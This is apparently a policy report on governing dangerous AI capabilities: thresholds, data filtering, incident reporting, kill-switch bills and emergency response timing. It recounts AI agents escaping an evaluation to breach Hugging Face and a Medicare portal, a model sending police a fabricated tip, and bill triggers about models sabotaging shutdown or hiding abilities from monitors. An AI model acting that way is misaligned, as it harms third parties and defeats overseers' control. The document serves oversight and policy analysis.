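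Most companies describe their thresholds in words, which Microsoft argues is more flexible while the science is still developing. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but also easier to train towards. The EU's code of practice asks developers to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California's law leaves large developers to define their own thresholds.

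The companies therefore write the thresholds, run the tests and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. Of all the proposals listed in the 2024 survey, experts most disliked having companies alone set thresholds (average −1.43). They also opposed having governments set them alone (−0.42). Companies have a conflict of interest in judging their own models. Tests can also miss an ability, and they come too late if the developer is already using the model internally.

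### Knowledge left out of the training data

A developer can also delete dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. This is most attractive for open-weight models, because users can remove a model's refusals but can't easily teach it the missing knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, then checked those with a small classifier. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

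The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further, on the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually gave way within a few dozen training steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times better than the alternatives. But filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, so an attacker who already has the right documents could still get help understanding them.

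Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Removing text about weapons of mass destruction from the pretraining data lowered a model's score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without noticeable damage to its other abilities. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on a model that knows a lot.

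Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Their largest filtered model was as weak at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering worked better as models got bigger, although all of their models were tiny by commercial standards.

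Filtering training data takes little compute, but it takes knowledge away from legitimate users too. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need much of the same biology as an attacker. The developer also has to decide before training and can't easily reverse the decision later. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a model can learn a lot about breaking into software by learning to write it.

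### Tools, access and users

The developer of a finished model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters over its conversations, keep it off the internet, or sell its riskiest features only to vetted customers. In the power-company case, a rule that let the model connect only to approved computers might have prevented the break-in even though the testers had missed the model's ability to hack.

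These limits are the easiest to adjust, because a developer can change them overnight. They fail if someone gets past the filters or gets hold of the weights.

Developers usually set these limits themselves, but *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on the US government's growing control over AI, describes US officials intervening without a formal law. They stopped Anthropic from widening access to one programme and asked OpenAI to delay its 5.6 models. Leicht expects more of this and worries that intelligence agencies will make the decisions in secret. Informal control can work quickly, but outsiders can't tell which abilities worry officials, and developers can't predict what officials will allow.

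### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how a threshold on tested abilities and a limit on access work together. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). So some of the work had been done under weaker rules until then.

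On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

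Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training and built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On the new test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, Astra also found a way to take over a computer when the computer's browser opened a single file.

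OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it judged that its safeguards made the risk of severe harm small enough. It trained the model to refuse more hacking requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also added monitoring that stops the model if it seems to be acting without permission. The company initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for people who defend computer systems.

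The threshold slowed training at OpenAI. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. The safeguards also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

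In November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, for selected customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that it completed 95% of the tasks in one test of attacks on remote systems, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. The Critical threshold therefore limited who could use the ability but did not stop OpenAI from developing it further. Some security researchers think even this was too strict, because the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

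OpenAI deserves some credit for applying a rule that delayed its own product. But it also wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August the company was already rewriting the framework that contains the threshold.

### Margins that tighten when abilities rise quickly

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to fund more of their lending with their owners' money, or capital, so that the owners absorb losses first. Riskier loans need more capital. Regulators can also demand an extra buffer when lending across the economy grows unusually fast, and relax it later. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for the models that AI developers use internally. Developers would face requirements for more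 testing, stronger isolation and slower expansion instead of more capital.

The size of a model's buffer would depend on three measures. The main one estimates how much damage the model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. The fourth measure is the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model, where an hour counts for less if the tester depends on the developer or has little access. The fifth is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

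In Mehta's example, a research agent has C = 3 × 10^26, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15, which multiply to 3.15 × 10^25. Because the developer has disclosed only some of what the agent can do, the regulator uses the highest plausible values for A and R, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to about 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at an invented threshold of 5 × 10^25. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the agent, but after discounts only 588 count toward the required 1,000. The developer has to stop the agent from changing production software, and may not give it more users or tools until independent testers have examined it.

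Mehta's Capability Surge Index would help the regulator decide when to tighten the buffers for everyone. It measures how fast the total compute-at-risk of the most important developers has grown over the past few weeks or quarters. If the total rose from 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 in a quarter, the growth would be 50%. Two faster signals supplement it: whether models are crossing dangerous-ability thresholds, and how quickly AI agents are improving on standard tests. The index wouldn't change the buffers automatically, but the regulator would have to respond to it publicly and give reasons, as bank regulators do when lending grows quickly.

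The index has a flaw because Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the leading system. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous at once, every value of A would stay the same, and the total would rise only if compute did. The index would then miss the kind of industry-wide surge it is meant to detect, unless the two faster signals caught it.

Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. Accountants can check a bank's capital, but nobody can audit an AI model's abilities in the same way. When investors doubt a bank, regulators can see its share price fall, but no market continuously prices the risk from an AI model. AI abilities also change within weeks or months, whereas lending booms last years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a harmful AI system that has already spread. Developers might also game the measures,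 as banks did with theirs. Mehta proposes testing the measures in exercises before relying on them, which seems right, because precise-looking numbers could otherwise make a weak safeguard look strong.

### Choices for the rule-writer

A fixed limit is easy to check and hard to weaken quietly, but a fixed compute threshold covers less as training methods improve. Other limits can be adjusted. OpenAI can rewrite its own thresholds, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold, and a California agency recommends updates to the state's definitions. It is probably better to have a public body make the adjustments and give reasons for them, because a company about to cross a limit has the strongest motive to move it.

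Whether the limit should apply to training or to release depends on which failure it is meant to prevent. A limit on release can draw on test results and is well suited to preventing misuse by customers, but it cannot stop a model from breaking out during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. For open-weight models, release is the last point at which a limit can work. A limit on training covers all of these cases, but it also blocks models that would have proved harmless.

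The rule-writer also has to choose between a hard cap and conditional safeguards. The 2024 survey used "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds. Red lines make most sense where no known safeguard would work or nobody could undo the harm. Conditional safeguards give up fewer benefits and suit dangers that a developer can monitor and stop, but their strictness depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

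Most experts in the survey wanted separate thresholds for separate purposes. One policy could therefore use compute to decide who must test, test results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and red lines to prohibit a few abilities. The EU and California already have compute thresholds and some testing duties, but neither lists abilities that no general-purpose model may have.

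## Writing the emergency plan: triggers, reporting and legal powers

Capability limits don't remove all danger, so governments also need a plan for when a model does something dangerous. The plan has to specify what counts as an incident, who must report it and how fast, who can order a response, what they can order, and how the emergency ends.

The guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released on 16 October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, groups ten practices into five stages and is a good starting point for an emergency plan.

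| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting any agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Inform the public |

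China's four phases cover nearly the same topics but address different readers. China's emergency system, which Zhang and colleagues trace to the early 2000s, gives public bodies defined responsibilities and the means to mobilise resources quickly. The American agencies write mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision, and government officials appear mostly as recipients of reports. A legislature that copied the ten practices into law would give companies good instructions but would not give anyone else emergency powers.

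The practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If courts adopt the practices, developers can more easily predict what a court will require. In the analysis by Kolstad and colleagues, a company that can predict this fairly well takes more care than one that has no idea.

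### What counts as an incident

In a control incident, an AI agent breaches the limits its operator set, so the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking and include an agent moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders, exploiting a weakness that somebody left open by mistake, and making an unapproved payment. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

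The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. The security executive writing in TechRadar calls this a blind spot.

The agencies draw this distinction because attacks on computer systems already have their own response procedures. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering dividing its main incident-response guide in a similar way, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Investigators need to know which kind of incident they are dealing with, since an agent tricked by an attacker may need better filters, while one that strayed on its own may need retraining.

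The distinction works badly as a trigger, though. When staff at the power company see an AI agent inside their network, they can't yet tell whether a hacker planted its instructions. If the plan makes them wait to find out, they lose the hours when containment would help most. It seems better to start the response when someone sees an agent breaching its limits, and to work out the cause afterwards.

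A plan also needs levels of severity, so that minor events go to a duty officer and serious ones are reported to a minister. The American agencies recommend that developers score severity. China's 2025 guidelines for generative AI set the scale in advance, with four levels of severity and ten categories of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophe" for events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

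Damage on that scale is a poor trigger by itself, because by the time anyone has counted the casualties it is too late to contain much. Test results can trigger a response earlier, as with the red lines that Wasil and colleagues recommend. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with two kinds of line in July 2025. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line can face restrictions on further development or release. An emergency plan could use a yellow line to put responders on alert.

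### Who reports, and how fast

Several governments have set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to them. The EU's deadlines come from its voluntary code of practice, but developers that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
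| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

These clocks start when the developer learns of the incident, which may be long after it happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model committed in May.

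A reporting deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because even a 24-hour deadline would have started running 72 days late. That case called for better monitoring. The Medicare breach shows a second weakness, that the affected government may not receive the report. California's rules send reports to the state and the EU's send them to European authorities, but no deadline in the table requires a developer to notify Australia. OpenAI could have met every deadline without telling the Australian government about the breach.

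The agencies' eighth practice would fill this gap if developers followed it. It calls on them to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it only passed through on the way to its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. A law could make this a duty with its own deadline. The first notice could briefly identify the system the agent entered and when, with a full explanation to follow, so that the developer has no reason to wait for its investigation to finish.

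Developers also need to feel safe reporting. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. NIST, NSA and CISA invite developers who have met their legal duties to report near misses voluntarily, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. Congress may make reporting mandatory. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who co-sponsored the House kill-switch bill, had already proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, which would require AI developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

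Incident reports need reliable evidence. The agencies want developers to keep the model's weights, saved copies from partway through training, and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter, including records of blocked actions. Humans should verify the main facts, and any AI model that helps with the analysis should come from a different family than the one under investigation. In TechRadar, the security executive suggests also using records from the system the agent entered, because the agent doesn't write those, and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. These practices may conflict with privacy rules and companies' schedules for deleting data, and the National Law Review article advises companies to settle such conflicts before an incident.

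### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Reporting deadlines and voluntary practices don't give a government the power to order anything. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would create that power, and it is detailed enough to show which parts of such a law are hard to draft.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers such a system only if the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company provides only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

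Read literally, these conditions leave large gaps. A model that a developer uses only in-house falls outside the bill, however dangerous it is. So does a new company's first product, because it earned nothing the year before. The revenue clause refers to revenue from "such technology", so a strict reading might even exempt an established developer's newest model during its first year. As computing gets cheaper, fewer models will cost $100 million to develop. The bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, which could close some of these gaps.

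**Triggers.** Four kinds of "covered incident" would allow the Secretary to act, all of them outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from whatever monitors it or can shut it down.
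- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The second trigger applies only after a disaster has happened, and someone must add up the damage during the emergency. The fourth has the opposite problem, because it has no threshold of harm. A customer-service agent that becomes fixated on ending conversations quickly is pursuing a goal nobody intended, which could be enough to meet the definition. The bill's examples of loss of control are much more serious, such as a system that obtains its own weights without authorisation or disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, but the wording doesn't limit the trigger to them. The requirement that any order be proportionate would stop the Secretary from shutting down a model over something trivial, but putting a threshold of seriousness in the definition itself would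 be cleaner.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring developers to maintain the ability to stop running the model, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider, but not necessarily require, gentler steps such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

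The gentler steps are meant for cases with evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. The emergency power is narrower, because the Secretary can give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". If a developer's testers found that a model already on sale could break into power networks, and the developer refused to withdraw it, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident before giving an order. A drafter who wants the power to prevent incidents could add a separate trigger for credible and imminent risk that allows only the mildest orders.

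The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The company then operates the switch itself. It has to act "as soon as practicable", keep the model's weights and records, warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Federal officials must verify this through audits, on-site inspections or other forensic reviews.

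**Penalties.** The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. One exception could weaken these penalties. The bill doesn't count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. An off switch that fails in an emergency because of a software bug would seem to qualify. The exception makes sense for late paperwork, but drafters should exclude the shutdown mechanism from it.

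**Appeal.** A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request is refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, no end date for the order and no conditions for lifting it.

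### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Anadolu Agency described OpenAI's disclosure of the breach as the bill's immediate catalyst, but the copy on Lieu's website is stamped as drafted on 13 July, so at least some of the text is older than the disclosure. That may explain why the bill fits the breach so poorly.

The first obstacle is that the bill probably wouldn't cover one of the two models OpenAI used, because that model had no customers outside the company. The public could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other, more advanced model was still in internal testing.

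The exemption for structured testing is a bigger obstacle, because the breach began in an evaluation. Anadolu Agency concluded that the incident might not have triggered the proposed law. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models reached somebody else's computers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and the open internet isn't one. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, and OpenAI's lawyers could say the models were still working on the test.

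They could make the same argument about the fourth trigger. According to OpenAI, the models were pursuing a narrowly defined testing objective, which would mean they had the goal their developer gave them but used terrible means to reach it. The bill defines loss of control mainly by the system's goal, whereas NIST, NSA and CISA ask whether an agent's actions breached its limits. Under the agencies' definition, the breach is plainly a control incident, and nobody has to work out the models' goal. That definition would work better in the bill too.

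The exemption makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding what they can do, and few would run such tests if every result could bring an emergency order. A drafter can keep this protection but end it when an agent reaches any system that the testers don't control or don't have permission to use. Breaking into another company's systems would then count as an incident, while scheming inside the test environment would remain a research finding.

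Even with those two changes, officials could have issued an order only if they had learned of the breach in time. The bill gives companies 15 days to report. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A government order would more often keep a model from returning to service than stop the first attack.

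### Who holds the switch

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to shut down an AI model with the company that developed it. As he described it, anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the developer would be responsible for using it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reported that on 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it.

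Kennedy's approach has advantages. The developer's staff see the logs first and know what switching the model off will break, and no official gains a power that a later government could abuse. The shutdown also doesn't have to wait for officials to consult one another. But a developer loses revenue for every hour the model is off and may persuade itself that the problem is minor, in which case nobody else can order a shutdown.

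The EU gives the decision to a regulator. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act on a risk before a disaster happens, which the Secretary of Homeland Security couldn't do under H.R. 9917. But it can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has found one, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making any request. This procedure is better suited to a model that looks too dangerous to stay on the market than to an attack already under way.

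| Instrument | Who decides on a shutdown | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA | The developer | Published, voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Still in House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Not passed; fast-track attempt blocked in September |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | In force; Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 |

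Both American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Moran is to co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety that plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A group of business leaders has called for mandatory incident reporting and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. It is still unclear which committee would handle such a law, because Democratic leaders disagree about whether to create a special panel on AI.

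The EU Act's withdrawal and recall provisions and Kennedy's duty apply to models on sale, and H.R. 9917 exempts tests. Of the four instruments in the table, only the voluntary one is written mainly for training and evaluation, which is when OpenAI's models escaped.

### Keeping emergency powers narrow and temporary

When Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. He also mentioned search engines, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay.

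H.R. 9917 addresses part of Paul's worry because its thresholds exclude small makers of prescription software, which earn far less than $500 million a year. But their software may run on a large developer's model, and if the Secretary shuts down that model, the doctor's software stops too. A working fallback, such as the bill's option of moving customers to an earlier version, protects the doctor. Requiring developers to prepare and test one before any emergency would help.

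The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues more broadly against open-ended emergency powers, mainly those of state governors. Legislators wrote state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but many of these laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. Fear of AI could tempt governors to use all of these powers. In a poll the institute cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity.

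Its evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's governor could extend emergencies indefinitely under a 1945 law until the state's supreme court struck it down. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislatures in Kentucky and Ohio passed their own limits. These changes came after governors had used the powers, which made the arguments more partisan than they needed to be. The pandemic shows how hard it is to write limits during a crisis, though it can't show how officials would behave in an AI emergency.

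The institute wants limits on emergency powers set beforehand. Declaring an emergency should require objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, and not just public anxiety or a developer's unexamined warning. The declaration should lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it. Even then it should expire after a fixed time, and each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence. The law should also exclude the most sweeping powers from AI emergencies. A governor could still act in the first hours under these limits.

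The first limit is the hardest to apply to AI. In a control incident, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence, and independent experts could take days to examine it. A law can deal with this by requiring more proof the longer an order lasts. For example, the Secretary could issue a 72-hour order on reasonable grounds, such as a warning from the developer's own staff. Extending it to 14 days would require an independent technical body to confirm the danger, and anything longer would need approval from outside the executive. If the developer withheld records that the technical body needed, the order could stay in force until the developer handed them over.

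For the last step, a court may be better than a legislature. Cato's legislative vote makes sense for a declaration that gives a governor wide powers over a whole state. An order against one company's model is more like an injunction, and a judge can hear confidential evidence that the company probably wouldn't want disclosed in Congress. H.R. 9917 has the right court but leaves it to the company to start the case. It would be better if the order expired unless the government went to court to defend it.

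Expiry alone isn't a safe ending either, because a dangerous model, unlike a flood, doesn't subside, and it is just as dangerous on day 15 if nobody has repaired it. The agencies' seventh practice offers a test for restarting. As the National Law Review summarises it, the developer rebuilds the system from verified copies, fixes the flaws that the agent exploited, and checks that the monitors and the shutdown mechanism work. It also replays the agent's recorded actions against the new controls to see whether they would have caught it, and documents the remaining risk it has accepted. The replay is a minimum, because it tests the controls only against what the agent did last time.

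Incidents during training need extra care. Developers train agents partly by rewarding success, so an agent that is rewarded for breaking its limits can learn to do so again if the same training continues. But punishing the behaviour that monitors catch may teach the agent to avoid the monitors. The agencies recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect later.

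An emergency order could therefore end either when the developer passes the restart test or when the government fails to prove that it still needs the order. If the order lapses before the developer passes the test, the ordinary rules on release should apply, and a government that wants a permanent ban should have to legislate for one.

### Agreements between states

An American order can't protect people from a Chinese model. The Australian government had no independent way to learn what OpenAI's agent had done, and it heard about the Medicare breach only in September, even though Australia belongs to an intelligence-sharing partnership with the United States. Governments need to warn each other, and they need a designated place to send those warnings.

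After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, together with regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two governments need a shared understanding of which events either side should report. The American definition of a control incident could serve as a first draft. China's four levels of severity might be easier for Beijing to accept, and the two could agree to begin by reporting only events at the highest level.

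Chatham House, a British policy institute, compares such channels to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It argues that meetings of many states are too slow for an emergency, but that they help states develop a common vocabulary that private back-channels can then use. It also wants separate links between technical experts, who can often keep talking when diplomats can't. Such links helped governments respond to the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world.

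Chatham House mainly proposes that states draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready to sign. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft existed years before governments were willing to agree, so they could act fairly quickly when they became willing. A similar AI agreement would need its main obligations fixed in advance, with separable parts that states could match to the crisis, and would rely at least partly on existing enforcement bodies. The draft could also include red lines that trigger particular steps, such as sharing information about an attempt to use AI to design a biological weapon.

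The Kigali example supports only part of the proposal. It shows that a finished draft saves time once governments want an agreement, but it wasn't a response to a sudden emergency, and the gases it covers didn't change while the draft was waiting. A text about AI models could be out of date within a year. Drafts that define events, such as an agent entering another country's systems without permission, would probably stay current longer than drafts that define models.

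Chatham House recommends that domestic crisis powers start automatically under conditions set in advance. Governments could then quickly demand data from companies, impose temporary restrictions and open their international channels, all subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. This is in tension with Cato's demand for findings and votes, but the two are compatible if the only automatic steps are those that do little damage in a false alarm, such as reporting, preserving evidence and warning other governments. A shutdown can do a lot of damage if the alarm is false, so a named official should have to decide on it.

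Chatham House also wants allied governments to create rapid-response teams of technical experts, as the World Health Organization does in disease outbreaks. It would base them in the international network of AI safety institutes, which already have agreements with frontier developers. Such a team could have helped Australian officials work out what the agent had done, once they knew about it. Institutes outside the network would have fewer resources to draw on, and Chatham House suggests shared regional centres for countries that can't afford their own investigators. It also suggests countries such as Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE as neutral places to negotiate.

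None of these channels works if the company doesn't tell the first government, and Chatham House points out that companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. A simple fix would be to add a forwarding duty to the reporting deadlines. When a developer tells its own government that an agent has entered a system abroad, that government would have to pass the warning on within a day, unless the developer can show that it has already told the victim.

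## Stopping a dangerous system in time

The legal power to order a shutdown helps only if the order takes effect before the harm becomes permanent. Someone has to notice that a system is doing something dangerous, someone has to choose a measure, and the measure has to work. A response succeeds if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until irreversible harm

where the time until irreversible harm runs from the system's first dangerous action. Responders can usually repair the damage from an evening's blackout or replace a stolen password. They can't reverse a death, the release of a pathogen, or the spread of a model's weights to computers that nobody can trace.

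The earlier formula multiplied the chances of these three steps. The inequality also reflects that all three must fit within the same limited time. If staff detect a failure within minutes, officials have time to discuss it for an hour. If detection takes a week, a law that cuts decision time from a day to an hour will rarely change the outcome.

### One break-in, two kinds of model

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a power company's network and, 30 hours later, unless someone intervenes, destroys equipment that will take months to replace. In one version, the agent runs on a model hosted on the developer's own computers. In the other, someone has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers. The timings are invented.

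| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the network | Hour 0 | Hour 0 |
| Someone notices | Hour 2 | Hour 20 |
| Investigators know where the model is running | Hour 3 | Hour 44 |
| Someone with authority decides to stop it | Hour 4 | Hour 50 |
| The model stops | Hour 5 | Hour 52 |

The hosted response finishes with 25 hours to spare. The developer's staff can monitor the agent's requests and identify the account that sent them from their logs, and the duty officer can cut the model off without asking anyone outside the company.

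With the open-weight model, the developer has no traffic to monitor. The power company's staff have to notice the intruder, trace it through several firms' networks and persuade a cloud company to cut off a paying customer. They finish 22 hours too late. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough, because the remaining steps take 32 hours. Even if staff had noticed the intruder at hour 2, they would have finished at hour 34. Whoever started the agent can also restart it elsewhere.

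The power company can act faster by disconnecting the affected systems itself. If that takes two hours after its staff notice the intruder, it is done by hour 22. Disconnecting is more disruptive than blocking an account, since engineers may have to run equipment by hand for a while, but it works no matter who is running the model.

Real responders don't know the deadline. Suppose the harm has the same chance of becoming irreversible in every hour until it does, and this takes 30 hours on average. A response that takes T hours then has an e^(−T/30) chance of finishing in time. The chance is 85% for the hosted response, 48% for the power company's disconnection, and 18% for the search for the rented computers. Shortening the hosted response from five hours to one would raise its chance to 97%.

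### The Hugging Face breach as a response

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the agents took their first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July (day 0 in the table), according to Hugging Face's reconstruction as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI dates the serious compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
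| 0 | 9 July | Agents take their first action against Hugging Face |
| 2 | 11 July | Agents start running commands on its servers |
| 4 | 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off network access and the attack ends |
| 7 | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 10 | 19 July | OpenAI gets a security alert and starts stopping the evaluation |
| 11 | 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins wider containment |
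| 12 | 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 16 | 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
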